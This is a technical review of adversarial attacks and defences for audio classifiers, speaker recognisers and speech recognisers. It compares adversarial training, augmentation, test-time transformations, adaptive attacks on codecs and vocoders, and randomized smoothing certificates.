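A fixed ε isn't an ideal limit for audio, because it treats quiet and loud clips alike. With ε = 0.002, the noise is at least 40 decibels below a clip whose typical amplitude is 0.2, but it may be only 20 decibels below one with an amplitude of 0.02. Lu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Audio Classifiers*, propose setting the budget as a signal-to-noise ratio instead, and show that this amounts to an L2 budget scaled to the clip:

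$$\|\delta\|_2 = \|x\|_2 \cdot 10^{-\mathrm{SNR}/20}$$

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 decibels, the perturbation's L2 norm is about 3% of the clip's. Because the ratio determines the norm, an attacker can run an ordinary L2 attack and know in advance how loud the perturbation will be relative to the clip. Researchers can also use the ratio to compare perturbations computed under different norms.

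### Keyword spotting and robust distillation

Differences in perturbation budget explain an apparent contradiction between results in speaker recognition and keyword spotting. In *Adversarial Robustness in Speech Commands*, Hwang (2023) trained a keyword model on FGSM examples at a signal-to-noise ratio of 40 decibels, then attacked it at 45 decibels. The training raised accuracy from 64.4% to 86.4% under FGSM and from 21.0% to 85.0% under PGD with 45 iterations. The drop in accuracy that Hwang reports for FGSM suggests that the undefended model scored about 93.5% on clean speech.

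One-step training worked against a many-step attack here, although it had failed completely for Jati and colleagues. The most likely reason is that their noise was about 15 decibels louder, or more than five times larger in amplitude. The loss is close to linear over a very small region, so a single step finds nearly the worst perturbation, but over a larger region the loss curves and a single step can miss it. The different networks and tasks in the two experiments may also have contributed.

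Keyword spotters often run on phones and speakers with little memory, so it matters whether a tiny network can be robust. *VIC-KD* (2023) compares networks of very different sizes on one-second commands from Google Speech Commands. Its adversarial training uses TRADES, which adds a penalty to the normal loss on clean clips if the network gives different outputs for a clip and its perturbed copy. The attack is AutoAttack with ε = 0.0015.

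| Network | Weights | Ordinary training: clean / attacked | TRADES: clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2vec 2.0 | 94.4 million | 99.07% / 9.40% | 97.58% / 93.80% |
| WavLM | 94.4 million | 98.94% / 6.48% | 97.95% / 94.79% |
| XVector | 80,400 | 96.43% / 3.09% | 94.70% / 80.33% |
| TC-ResNet | 67,700 | 94.95% / 2.67% | 93.69% / 79.25% |

With 12 classes, guessing would score about 8%. Despite pre-training on large amounts of speech, the two big networks did no better than chance under attack. TRADES raised their accuracy under attack above 93% and lowered their accuracy on clean speech by only one or two points. The small networks gained nearly as much. This version of AutoAttack omits the standard set's gradient-free search, leaving only gradient-based attacks, so the accuracies under attack could be somewhat too high.

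In knowledge distillation, a small "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a large "teacher", but it does not pick up the teacher's robustness. With an adversarially trained WavLM teacher, an XVector student reached 96.62% on clean speech and 7.19% under attack.

Robust distillation therefore attacks the student during training. In VIC-KD, the teacher receives one randomly altered version of a clip, while the student receives another with a ten-step adversarial perturbation on top. The loss has four parts:

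- The TRADES loss trains the student to name the right command with and without the perturbation.
- An invariance term pulls the student's internal representation towards the teacher's.
- A variance term stops the student from giving every clip the same representation.
- A covariance term discourages it from storing the same information twice, which a network this small can't afford.

With an ordinary WavLM teacher, the XVector student scored 95.92% on clean speech and 86.08% under attack, both higher than with TRADES alone. Two earlier methods of robust distillation reached 78.33% and 81.30% under attack. Making the teacher robust first barely improved the results of any of these methods. Training took four times as long as with the better of the two earlier methods, but the trained student runs at the same speed.

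### When the attack in training is too weak

Two newer studies report that adversarial training improved accuracy on clean audio, but neither gives strong evidence that it protects against attacks. In *I Can Hear You*, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained RawNet3, a network that takes raw waveforms as input, to detect synthetic voices. They compared it with a version trained with RandAugment, which applies a few randomly chosen distortions to each clip, and with two versions that combined RandAugment with adversarial training. One kind of adversarial training perturbed the waveform, and the other, F-SAT, perturbed only the strength of frequencies between 4 and 8 kHz, which the detector relies on heavily to identify fake voices. The table shows accuracy with and without an attack on the waveform.

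| Training | Real, clean | Fake, clean | Real, attacked | Fake, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.1% | 75.9% | 97.9% | 3.5% |
| RandAugment | 97.6% | 94.7% | 74.7% | 66.1% |
| RandAugment and waveform attacks | 94.7% | 82.5% | 87.1% | 12.4% |
| RandAugment and F-SAT | 97.5% | 96.4% | 90.2% | 88.0% |

The second row looks like the most favorable result for augmentation in any audio experiment so far, but it comes from a weak attack. Augmentation alone raised the share of attacked fakes that the detector caught from 3.5% to 66.1%. The attack took only two steps of 0.4ε each, so it couldn't use its full budget when starting from the original clip. It also left the undefended detector more accurate on real voices than it had been without an attack. A working untargeted attack that keeps the most harmful perturbation it finds can't raise accuracy, because the unaltered clip is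 always among the candidates.

These results are equally consistent with a defence that stops an attack and one that only slows it. Running a hundred-step attack on the RandAugment model would show which it is. The poor result for waveform attacks is also surprising, since adversarial training normally helps most against the attack used in training. Zhang and colleagues suspect that perturbing the whole waveform disrupts too many of the features that separate real from fake. The targeted version may well be better, but a two-step test can't show by how much.

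Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, used longer attacks, and their defence mostly failed. Their networks learned bird species from clean, close-up recordings and had to recognise them in noisy field recordings. Training combined TRADES with small harmful changes to the weights, and used single-step perturbations of the spectrogram with ε = 0.1 to save time. The average precision across species and test sites, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.38 to 0.41 for an ordinary convolutional network and from 0.38 to 0.42 for AudioProtoPNet, which compares each sound with learned examples.

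To measure robustness, they ran ten PGD steps to raise the classification loss and computed a score that is 1 when an attack does no harm and 0 when it destroys all performance. At ε = 0.01, a tenth of the perturbation limit used in training, AudioProtoPNet scored 0.15 and the convolutional network 0.10. At ε = 0.05 and above, every model scored below 0.01. The networks resisted better when the attack targeted their internal features: at ε = 0.05, adversarial training raised AudioProtoPNet's score from 0.02 to 0.56. However, an attacker who wants a wrong label would choose the loss-based attack. The training clearly improved recognition in the field, but as protection it had the same weakness as one-step training in speaker recognition.

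### Filters against models trained with SpecAugment

Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues, in *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations*, published in 2026, attacked classifiers that had all trained with SpecAugment, along with mixup, volume changes and shifts in time. The attack multiplies each mel band by a constant for the whole clip, as a different microphone or room might. Every multiplier starts at 1 and must stay between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. At each step, the attacker sums the gradient over time within each band and moves that band's multiplier in the direction that raises the loss:

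$$h_i \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\Big(h_i + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\big(\nabla_x L\big)_{i,j},\; 1-\varepsilon,\; 1+\varepsilon\Big)$$

This attack adjusts only 128 numbers against PaSST, a transformer, and 64 against CNN14, a convolutional network, whereas a conventional attack can change every audio sample or spectrogram cell independently. Even at small ε, it greatly reduced accuracy on musical instruments (NSynth), environmental sounds (ESC-50) and spoken commands (SpeechCommands). In five of the six combinations of network and dataset, it reduced accuracy significantly more than random search over the same filters.

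This attack is a particularly telling test of SpecAugment because frequency masking also applies a filter that stays constant over the clip, replacing whole bands and leaving the others alone. Training with these masks exposed the network to thousands of crude filters, but an attacker could still find subtle ones that fooled it. The masks covered bands at random, and they could remove a band but never make it slightly louder. Dettmer and colleagues didn't attack a network trained without SpecAugment, so the masks may have helped a little, but they fell far short of stopping the attack.

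Adversarial training on the same kind of filter did much better. Dettmer and colleagues trained a PaSST network at each of ten budgets ε from 0.1 to 1, and accuracy under attack improved on all three datasets, even for networks trained with very small ε. Each network's accuracy fell once the attack exceeded its training budget. Larger training budgets also somewhat lowered accuracy on clean clips, and training took up to ten times as long.

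Even these robust accuracies are upper limits. At ε = 1, the attacker can set every multiplier to zero and leave the network nothing to classify, but the attack didn't reliably find this solution. A better search would therefore lower accuracy further at large budgets. The test also covers only the filters used in training, so it doesn't show whether the networks would resist noise added to the waveform.

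### Adding augmentation to adversarial training

There is little audio evidence on combining the two methods, but most of it is favourable. Lu and colleagues used APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD from AutoAttack, for adversarial training. Adding an audio form of CutMix, which cuts two clips and joins the pieces, improved robustness on UrbanSound8K. In the image experiments described earlier, CutMix on its own made networks much easier to attack, so an augmentation that reduces robustness by itself can still improve it when combined with adversarial training.

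*VIC-KD* tests a broader set of random alterations, including noise, reverberation, speed changes and dropped chunks of the waveform. Dropping chunks is close to SpecAugment's time masking. With a WavLM teacher and a TC-ResNet student, the alterations improved robust accuracy for every distillation method. The two earlier robust methods did worse than plain TRADES without the alterations and better with them. Since all the alterations were applied as a set, the contribution of the dropped chunks is unknown.

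Qi and colleagues use augmentation in the attack itself. Their speech recognition method, WAPAT, perturbs the sequence of phoneme-like units that the recogniser extracts from a clip, not the waveform. It computes one perturbation for the original clip and another for an augmented copy, which may have altered pitch, added noise, a missing frequency band, silenced stretches or reverberation. The attack seeks a high transcription loss, with an extra term that favours perturbations that produce similar predictions for both versions. The idea is that the recogniser learns little from a perturbation that works only on one exact recording.

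They trained on 100 hours of LibriSpeech and measured the average word error rate over a benchmark of other kinds of speech, including meetings, talks and noisy recordings.

| Training | Average word error rate |
|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 36.47% |
| SpecAugment | 36.19% |
| Waveform augmentation | 34.18% |
| Phoneme adversarial training, no augmentation | 35.18% |
| WAPAT | 32.58% |

The combination outperformed each method alone, and SpecAugment barely helped with unfamiliar speech. But Qi and colleagues never attacked the trained recogniser. They measured robustness to new speakers and conditions, which earlier results showed to be a poor guide to robustness against an attacker.
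A perturbation limit on phoneme units is also little guide to how loud a perturbation of the sound could be. The WAPAT results support the view that augmentation and adversarial examples teach a recogniser different things, but they don't show that combining them makes it harder to attack.

### Less overfitting to the training attacks

Image researchers have a more developed explanation of why combining adversarial training with augmentation works, and it starts with a problem called robust overfitting. As adversarial training continues, the network keeps getting better at resisting attacks on its training images, but its robust accuracy on new images eventually starts to fall. The network has learned to resist perturbations of the training images in a way that doesn't generalize.

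For some time, the evidence suggested that augmentation did not help, although it should, since it keeps changing the training examples. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) reviews earlier experiments on CIFAR-10 in which no augmentation beyond random padding and cropping improved robust accuracy, and stopping training early worked about as well as more elaborate remedies.

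*Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) found that augmentation helps adversarial training when it is combined with weight averaging, which uses a running average of the weights over many updates as the finished network, rather than the weights from the last update. With averaging, augmentation improved robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.93 percentage points over the previous best under an L∞ budget of 8/255, to 60.07%, and by 2.16 points under an L2 budget. The most effective augmentations combined pieces of different images, as CutMix does. The L∞ budget was eight times the one at which CutMix alone had made networks more fragile.

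Why would the same augmentation have opposite effects? Augmentation alone minimises an average, and nothing in it asks the network to withstand a chosen perturbation. The combined objective puts a maximum inside that average:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\,\mathbb{E}_{m}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(\theta, m(x+\delta), y\big)\Big]$$

with m standing, as before, for a random draw of masks or another alteration. Resistance to attack comes from the maximum. The average over m supplies more places at which to practise it, so the network can't get by on memorising its responses around a fixed set of clips.

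*Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) directly supports this explanation. Most adversarial training on images already includes a few simple augmentations, and removing each of them lowered robust accuracy and worsened the overfitting. Without any of them, robust accuracy stopped rising after the first 5% of training. Adding more varied augmentation reduced the overfitting step by step and also improved the best accuracy.

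Li and Spratling (2023) found that both the diversity and the "hardness" of augmentation matter, where hardness means how much more difficult the altered examples are to learn. *AROID* (2023) builds on that work by learning a suitable augmentation for each picture. According to the paper, once the altered examples are too hard for the network to fit, accuracy and even robustness decline, although overfitting keeps falling.

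Using a diverse set of augmentations seems to matter more than how well each one works alone. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024) reports tests on a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes have far fewer images than others. Only one augmentation, a change of contrast, improved robustness when added to adversarial training by itself. Three others clearly reduced robustness when used alone, but including them in a varied set still helped.

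These findings suggest that SpecAugment's masks alone would add little to adversarial training, and that combining them with noise, speed changes and reverberation would add more. The strong policies might be too hard for small networks. Park and colleagues' recognisers began to underfit under SpecAugment even without attacks in training, and a keyword spotter with 80,000 weights has much less capacity.

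Masking has another drawback in adversarial training, which is that heavy masks would make the training attacks weaker than real ones. A masked cell does not affect the loss, so its gradient is zero and the training attack can act only through the remaining cells. The trained network reads the whole spectrogram, so a real attacker can use every cell. A developer could compute the perturbation on the unmasked clip and apply the masks afterwards, or mask only some of the batches. A modest experiment could compare these options, and it would be more informative about SpecAugment's use in defence than any of the results above.

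### Clean accuracy and the cost for large models

Heinrich and colleagues review the disagreement over whether adversarial training must reduce accuracy on clean data. Several studies found a trade-off, especially when training data were plentiful. Other researchers argue that the trade-off is not inherent, because a classifier whose output changes slowly around each example could be both accurate and robust.

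The audio results lean towards a small loss. PGD training lowered the speaker recogniser's score by two points, and TRADES lowered the keyword spotters' scores by between 1.0 and 1.7 points on 12 commands. Lu and colleagues report no loss, while the birdsong networks improved. The test data may explain these differences. Jati and colleagues tested on held-out speech by the same readers in the same kind of recording, which an ordinary network already handled well. The bird recordings differed sharply from the training data, and learning to ignore small changes probably helped the networks handle the difference. Gains tended to be larger at sites that differed more from the training recordings, though with only seven sites the pattern is uncertain. At a site where ordinary training already did well, with an average precision of 0.68, adversarial training added at most 0.01.

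A loss of one or two points may be acceptable, but computation is a bigger obstacle for large speech models. *VIC-KD* reports that classifying one clip takes about 6,160 million multiplications with wav2vec 2.0 and 2.9 million with the small XVector network, a ratio of roughly 2,100, and adversarial training multiplies the number of passes needed. However, it can be limited to the last stage of training. The wav2vec 2.0 and WavLM networks in the table above were already pre-trained, and went through adversarial training only during ten passes over a set of short commands.

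It is less clear whether that would work for full speech recognition, because utterances are longer and an attacker can choose any sentence as the target. Qi and colleagues reduced the computation by fine-tuning on only 100 hours, attacking phoneme units instead of the waveform, and using single-step attacks, but they still list the longer training time as a limitation. Training with single-step attacks gave no protection against PGD in speaker recognition and very little in birdsong, though it is the most tempting way to save computation on a large model. A developer who uses it needs to test the finished model with a many-step attack before relying on it.

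## Transformations and random noise applied at test time

A defender can also alter each clip just before the model classifies it, for example by adding noise or compressing it. This often defeats an attack computed without the transformation, but much of the protection usually disappears once the attacker includes the transformation in the calculation. Randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a clip and takes a vote, can provide a mathematical guarantee against every attacker, but only for very small perturbations. Augmentation helps here because the vote works much better if the model has trained on the same kind of noise.

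### Random masks in training and at test time

SpecAugment leaves the trained model deterministic. Applying new random masks to every incoming clip would be a different defence, in which the attacker wouldn't know which parts of the spectrogram the model would receive.

Masking spectrograms during training and at test time would work well together. A model trained only on whole spectrograms would probably lose accuracy on masked ones, whereas a model trained with SpecAugment has already been trained on them. The test-time masking would be the defence, and SpecAugment would prepare the model for it.

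Test-time masks remove only part of the perturbation, and the rest may be enough to fool the classifier. In the linear model described earlier, the attack makes every input count against the correct class, so the model gives the wrong answer under any mask that leaves at least one input visible. Random masks might defeat a perturbation concentrated in a few frequency bands, but an attacker who knows about the masks can spread the perturbation over more bands.

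### Attacks computed without the defence

Early tests of test-time transformations used attacks designed without knowledge of the transformations. *Robustness of Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification* (Subramanian, Benetos and Sandler, 2019) tested four transformations on attacked clips from earlier work: adding white noise, compressing the clips as MP3 files, resampling to remove high frequencies, and adding the echo of a large hall. The clips came from four white-box attacks on five networks that sort sounds into 41 classes. The table gives averages over all networks and attacks.

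| Transformation | Clean clips that keep the correct label | Attacked clips that keep the attack's label | Attacked clips restored to the correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| White noise at 60 dB | 99.8% | 81.0% | 17.6% |
| White noise at 40 dB | 97.9% | 31.7% | 63.7% |
| White noise at 20 dB | 86.7% | 3.4% | 73.7% |
| MP3, 128 kbit/s | 99.9% | 83.7% | 15.7% |
| MP3, 48 kbit/s | 94.0% | 45.0% | 50.2% |
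| Resampling to 16 kHz | 85.8% | 42.4% | 47.9% |
| Hall reverberation | 82.9% | 4.1% | 67.1% |

White noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 decibels removed the attack's label from nearly all the adversarial clips, but it also made the classifier mislabel about one clean clip in eight. The perturbations were extremely quiet, with average signal-to-noise ratios between 50 and 56 decibels, so this noise had at least 30 times their amplitude. At 60 decibels, the noise was quieter than the perturbations, and most of them still worked.

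Attacks that minimise the change to a clip tend to leave it just inside the wrong class, where a further disturbance can easily push it out again. Subramanian and colleagues point out that an attacker could make these perturbations much louder before people noticed them. The defence also worked better on some sounds than others. On one network, neither the loudest noise nor the reverberation restored the correct label for any of the attacked gunshot clips.

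*Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) was a larger study with stronger attacks, though it too began with attackers unaware of the defence. It tested 22 transformations on a system that distinguished ten speakers with 99.8% accuracy. PGD with a budget of ε = 0.002 reduced that accuracy to zero. With random noise added at test time, the system kept 81.2% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD, but its clean accuracy fell to 89.2%. A low-pass filter gave no protection against the same attack.

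Taking more steps didn't help this attacker. With the noise defence, accuracy was 77.8% against a ten-step attack and slightly higher against a 100-step attack. The extra steps only refined the perturbation for the undefended system.

### How an attacker adapts

An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence. If the defence applies a transformation g, the attacker looks for a perturbation δ that makes the loss on g(x + δ) high, instead of the loss on x + δ. When g is an ordinary filter, this takes little extra work, because the chain rule gains just one more factor, as it did for the spectrogram.

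Compression is harder to attack because it rounds values, and rounding has no useful gradient. The attacker can run the real codec when computing the loss, then treat it as leaving the sound unchanged when computing the gradient. Athalye and colleagues used a similar substitution to break thermometer encoding. The method also worked for Chen and colleagues against variable-bit-rate AAC compression. Accuracy under a Carlini–Wagner attack fell from about 90% to about 20%, and the perturbation became at most 4 decibels louder.

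The same trick largely failed against MP3 and AAC at a constant bit rate, where the Carlini–Wagner attack needed perturbations 18 to 20 decibels louder. Chen and colleagues found that assuming the codec leaves the sound unchanged is a poor approximation for constant-rate codecs, partly because their output no longer lines up with the input in time, and they say a better substitute is needed. Until someone tests one, the result shows only that these codecs can resist a crude adaptive attack.

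For a random transformation, the attacker averages over the randomness at every step:

$$\nabla_\delta\; \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R} L\big(\theta,\, g_{r_i}(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

Each r_i is a fresh random draw, such as a new burst of noise or a new set of masks. Averaging the gradients over R draws mostly cancels the effects specific to any one draw, leaving a direction that raises the loss on most draws. The random error in the averaged gradient is proportional to 1/√R, so averaging 100 draws cuts the error to a tenth but takes 100 times the computation of a single draw.

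Random noise was one of the best defences against attackers unaware of it, but Chen and colleagues found it ineffective against white-box attackers who averaged in this way. It still hindered the black-box attacks the researchers tried, because those attacks estimate a direction from the system's outputs, which the noise makes unreliable. The researchers expect some black-box methods from image research to work better against it.

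### Rebuilding the sound

A defender can also rebuild the clip instead of disturbing it, using a model trained on clean speech and hoping the new version leaves out the perturbation. *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Villalba and colleagues, 2021) tested such defences on a recogniser that had to identify 40 speakers. One, a variational autoencoder, compresses the spectrogram into a narrow internal representation and expands it again. Another uses a vocoder to generate a new waveform from the spectrogram.

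Both defences are networks with usable gradients. The researchers ran one attack with approximate gradients, as if the attacker couldn't differentiate the defence, and another with exact gradients. They classed both as adaptive. The table gives the recogniser's accuracy, with BIM as the iterative attack.

| Defence | Gradient through the defence | Clean | BIM, ε = 0.001 | BIM, ε = 0.01 | Carlini–Wagner |
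|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100.0% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 1.4% |
| Adversarial training | – | 75.5% | 72.7% | 39.4% | 30.3% |
| Autoencoder | approximate | 98.9% | 67.2% | 12.7% | 56.1% |
| Autoencoder | exact | 99.4% | 35.3% | 1.3% | 50.2% |
| Vocoder | approximate | 99.5% | 99.7% | 99.5% | 98.8% |
| Vocoder | exact | 97.0% | 36.4% | 0.8% | 37.5% |
| Noise, then vocoder | approximate | 95.6% | 94.8% | 96.9% | 95.2% |
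| Noise, then vocoder | exact | 95.8% | 93.3% | 86.7% | 92.8% |

At ε = 0.01, the vocoder gave near-perfect protection against the approximate attack but none when the attacker used the exact gradient. Knowing that an evaluation was adaptive is therefore not enough, because the approximate attack also took account of the vocoder but approximated its behaviour poorly. The study's abstract reports an average accuracy of 93% for noise and vocoder combined, which matches the results under the approximate attacks. With exact gradients, the average over the study's 12 attack settings is about 76%.

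The remaining protection seems to come from the noise. In the ε = 0.01 test, noise alone kept accuracy at 97.7% on a recogniser trained for it, higher than noise and the vocoder together under exact gradients. But those figures may be too high as well. Chen and colleagues criticise an earlier study, which fits the description of this one, for mishandling the randomness of added noise. Longer attacks of 50 or 100 iterations also reduced accuracy for noise plus vocoder to between 70% and 78%, even with approximate gradients.

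Adversarial training looks poor in this comparison partly because Joshi and colleagues used training budgets of up to ε = 0.01, which lowered the recogniser's clean accuracy by a quarter. A version trained at ε = 0.001 kept 97.2% accuracy on clean speech and 90.3% under BIM at the same budget.

Diffusion purification is a more elaborate way of rebuilding a clip. It adds random noise, then cleans the clip in many small steps using a diffusion model, a generative network trained to remove noise. The added noise is meant to mask the perturbation, and the model fills in plausible sound. The defence is hard to evaluate because an attacker has to average over the noise and also carry the gradient back through all the cleaning steps, where it can vanish or explode. The vocoder results show how misleading an approximate gradient can be, even for a model that rebuilds the sound in a single pass.

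### Neural codecs

A neural codec is a learned compressor. Its encoder turns the sound into a series of vectors, and a quantiser replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a fixed codebook. A second codebook encodes the error left by the first, a third encodes the remaining error, and so on. A decoder then rebuilds the waveform. A codec with few codebooks discards much of the perturbation but also damages the speech, while one with many preserves both.

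In *Attack-Dependent Robustness of Neural Audio Codecs for Adversarial ASR*, Prescott, Lertpetchpun and Narayanan (2026) placed three neural audio codecs in front of two speech recognisers. They first used an untargeted PGD attack that did not account for the codec. At ε = 0.001, it raised the word error rate of Whisper's base model from 5.25% to 38.46%. EnCodec, one of the three, reduced the rate to 10.53% with six codebooks, while the conventional formats MP3 and Opus left it above 19%. An intermediate number of codebooks generally worked best.

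The next attack, which was adaptive, treated the codec as leaving the sound unchanged when computing gradients and averaged over eight slightly noisy copies at each step. With EnCodec in place, it produced a word error rate of only 7.10% at ε = 0.005. It used five times the budget and full knowledge of the defence, yet apparently did less harm than an attack that did not account for the defence. Since an informed attacker could always have reused the cruder attack, the low error rate points to a failure of the adaptive method.

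Prescott and colleagues found further evidence of this when the attack barely increased the loss it was supposed to maximise. They then replaced the codec's hard choice of the nearest codebook entry with an average of all the entries, weighted towards nearby ones, which has a useful gradient. They gradually sharpened the weights during the attack until the average was close to the hard choice, and tested the finished perturbation on the real codec.

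This codec-aware attack caused many more word errors when the codec used a small or intermediate number of codebooks, and it largely removed the advantage of an intermediate number. A stronger attack may exist, because the experimenters used the same sharpening schedule for every codec. A developer who had chosen the number of codebooks based on the first experiment would have tuned the defence to an attacker who didn't know about the codec.

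### Varying the numerical precision

A model can also introduce randomness without changing the sound. The same network can run at different numerical precisions, and the small rounding differences rarely affect the transcript of an ordinary clip. The transcript of an attacked clip is often less stable. In *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026), the recogniser picks one of three number formats at random for each clip. This needs no retraining and barely changes accuracy on clean speech for most of the models tested.

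The first test used targeted Carlini–Wagner attacks computed for one format. On English speech, between 27.5% and 66.2% of these attacks failed to produce the exact target under random precision, depending on the recogniser. This defence could block at most about two thirds of such attacks, because the recogniser runs in the attacker's format one time in three.

For the adaptive test, the attacker averaged the loss over all three formats, which were few enough that no random sampling was necessary. Every attack succeeded. On three German recognisers, the average segmental signal-to-noise ratio was 19 to 20 decibels in the non-adaptive attacks and 17 to 19 in the adaptive ones, so beating the defence required only slightly more noise.

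Pizarro and colleagues also used disagreement between the formats to detect attacks, and combined precision changes with a detector that measures the recogniser's uncertainty. With one combination, adaptive attackers had to make the perturbation roughly as loud as the speech (speech-to-perturbation ratios of about −0.5 to 3.6 decibels). A person listening could then tell attacked clips from clean ones, although the detector still couldn't. This protection is useful where someone hears the audio, but much less so where a clip goes straight from a file to the recogniser.

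### Random compression with adversarial training

The strongest result for a random transformation against adaptive attacks comes from combining it with adversarial training. Chen and colleagues, who built the SpeakerGuard testing platform, designed feature compression, which treats each time frame of a clip's acoustic features as a point, groups similar frames into clusters, and replaces each cluster with its average. The clustering starts from randomly chosen frames, so the same clip can produce a different result each time. Like time masking, feature compression randomly removes detail in time, but it merges frames instead of blanking them.

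They built the compression into a network that identifies 251 speakers and kept it in place during both adversarial training and testing. They did the same with other transformations. The table gives accuracy on clean speech and under an adaptive 100-step PGD attack at ε = 0.002. For random transformations, the attacker averaged the gradient over 50 draws at each step.

| Added to adversarial training | Clean | PGD, 100 steps |
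|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95.7% | 53.8% |
| Feature compression | 97.8% | 85.5% |
| Rounding of sample values | 95.7% | 64.1% |
| Random noise | 95.6% | 59.2% |
| Median smoothing | 92.8% | 44.1% |
| Downsampling | 95.3% | 44.1% |
| Average smoothing | 93.6% | 43.1% |

Three transformations raised robust accuracy and three lowered it. Feature compression's lead over plain adversarial training shrank from nearly 32 percentage points to 13.62 under a stronger attack. When Chen and colleagues averaged 275 draws per step and tuned the step size on a sample of 1,000 clips, accuracy with feature compression fell to 60.62%. Tuning the attack on the network with plain adversarial training reduced its accuracy to 47.0%. The study's abstract gives the difference as 13.62%, meaning percentage points.

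According to the abstract, the compression also increased the computation needed for the attack by two orders of magnitude. The tuned attack needed 275 gradients at each of 100 steps, or 27,500, compared with 100 for the network without compression. At the 50 batch gradients per second assumed earlier, attacking a batch would take about nine minutes instead of two seconds. A patient attacker can wait that long, so the lasting gain is the 13.62 points of accuracy rather than the extra computation.

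Chen and colleagues suggest that the random compression works partly like data augmentation, because it gives the network more varied examples during adversarial training. That would fit the image results in which augmentation reduced overfitting to the training attacks. But the compression was also random at test time, so the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Testing the same network with fixed starting frames for the clustering would show how much of the gain depends on randomness at test time.

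### A guarantee from noisy votes

Adaptive attacks can only show that a defence has survived so far. Randomized smoothing can prove that no perturbation below a certain size changes the answer. It adds Gaussian noise η, with standard deviation σ, to many copies of the clip, classifies each copy with the original model f, and returns the most common label:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_k\; \Pr\big[f(x+\eta)=k\big],\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

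Suppose the winning label's true share of the votes is at least p, with p above one half. Then the smoothed classifier g gives the same answer for every perturbation whose L2 norm is below

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. It gives 0 for a probability of 50%, about 1 for 84% and about 2.3 for 99%.

The guarantee holds because a small perturbation shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so it still overlaps the original one. The winning class loses votes fastest when the decision boundary is flat and at right angles to the shift. In that case, if its share of the votes starts at Φ(z), a perturbation of length d lowers it to Φ(z − d/σ). The share reaches one half when d = σz, so no shorter perturbation can change the prediction.

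*Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification* (Park, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026; not the group that introduced SpecAugment) applied the method to spoken keywords. For example, a defender might add noise with σ = 0.02 to a one-second clip of 16,000 samples with a typical amplitude of 1. If all 10,000 noisy copies receive the label "stop", the defender can conclude, with a 0.1% risk of error, that at least 99.93% of all possible noisy copies would receive it. This corresponds to 3.2 standard deviations, so R is 3.2 × 0.02, or 0.064. The median keyword clip in the study had this radius.

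The clip's L2 norm is about 126, so the guarantee covers perturbations at least 66 decibels quieter than the clip. The PGD attacks on speaker recognition described earlier were about 30 decibels quieter than the speech, so their relative amplitude was more than 60 times larger than the guarantee allows. The Gaussian noise is spread over all 16,000 samples and has a typical L2 norm of 2.5, about 40 times the guaranteed radius. Rajput and colleagues found a similar gap between the size of training noise and the margin it provides.

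Extra votes increase the radius only slightly. A million unanimous votes would raise it from 0.064 to about 0.087, but require a hundred times as many runs of the model. Louder noise increases the radius more quickly, but only if the model can still recognise the sound through it.

### Why smoothing needs noise in training

A model that hasn't been trained on loud Gaussian noise will label noisy copies of the same clip inconsistently, which shrinks the radius or makes the wrong label win the vote. Training with noise prevents this. To measure the effect, Joshi and colleagues took a speaker recogniser already trained on background sounds and reverberation, and tested it with and without extra training on Gaussian noise, and with and without noise of σ = 0.2 at test time. They used a single noisy copy of each clip instead of a vote, because more copies didn't improve the results.

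| Gaussian noise in training | Noise at test time | Clean | BIM, ε = 0.001 | BIM, ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 100.0% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Yes | No | 99.4% | 17.2% | 0.5% |
| No | Yes | 87.3% | 85.3% | 82.2% |
| Yes | Yes | 98.0% | 97.8% | 97.7% |

Training with noise gave almost no protection by itself, which agrees with Jati and colleagues' white-noise experiment. It helped by making the recogniser more accurate when noise was added at test time. With noise in both training and testing, clean accuracy recovered from 87.3% to 98.0%, and accuracy under the stronger attack rose by about 15 points.

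These results are for particular attacks, and a certificate would cover only some of them. At σ = 0.2, 10,000 unanimous votes would certify an L2 radius of 0.64. An attack with ε = 0.001 on a ten-second clip has an L2 norm of at most 0.4, so such a vote could guarantee that it fails. With ε = 0.01, the norm can reach 4, well beyond the certified radius, so the 97.7% in the table could fall under a stronger attack.

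What a certificate guarantees also depends on where the defender adds the noise. Park and colleagues could certify 68.42% of environmental sound clips with noise in the log-mel spectrogram and 65.53% with noise in the waveform. For keywords, the figures were 91.59% with spectrogram noise and 92.10% with waveform noise. The spectrogram and waveform percentages aren't comparable, because a limit on changes to the spectrogram doesn't translate into a fixed limit on changes to the sound. An attacker with access to the waveform may leave the region certified for the spectrogram by adding very little noise to a quiet passage.

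Even in the waveform, the same radius can correspond to different levels of noise relative to the clip. At σ = 0.0025, the median radius was 0.007996 for both keywords and environmental sounds, but this was 84 decibels below the keyword clips and 91 below the environmental ones. The difference arises because the environmental clips last five seconds and the keyword clips one. At the same typical amplitude, a longer clip has more total energy, so a perturbation of the same size is quieter relative to it.

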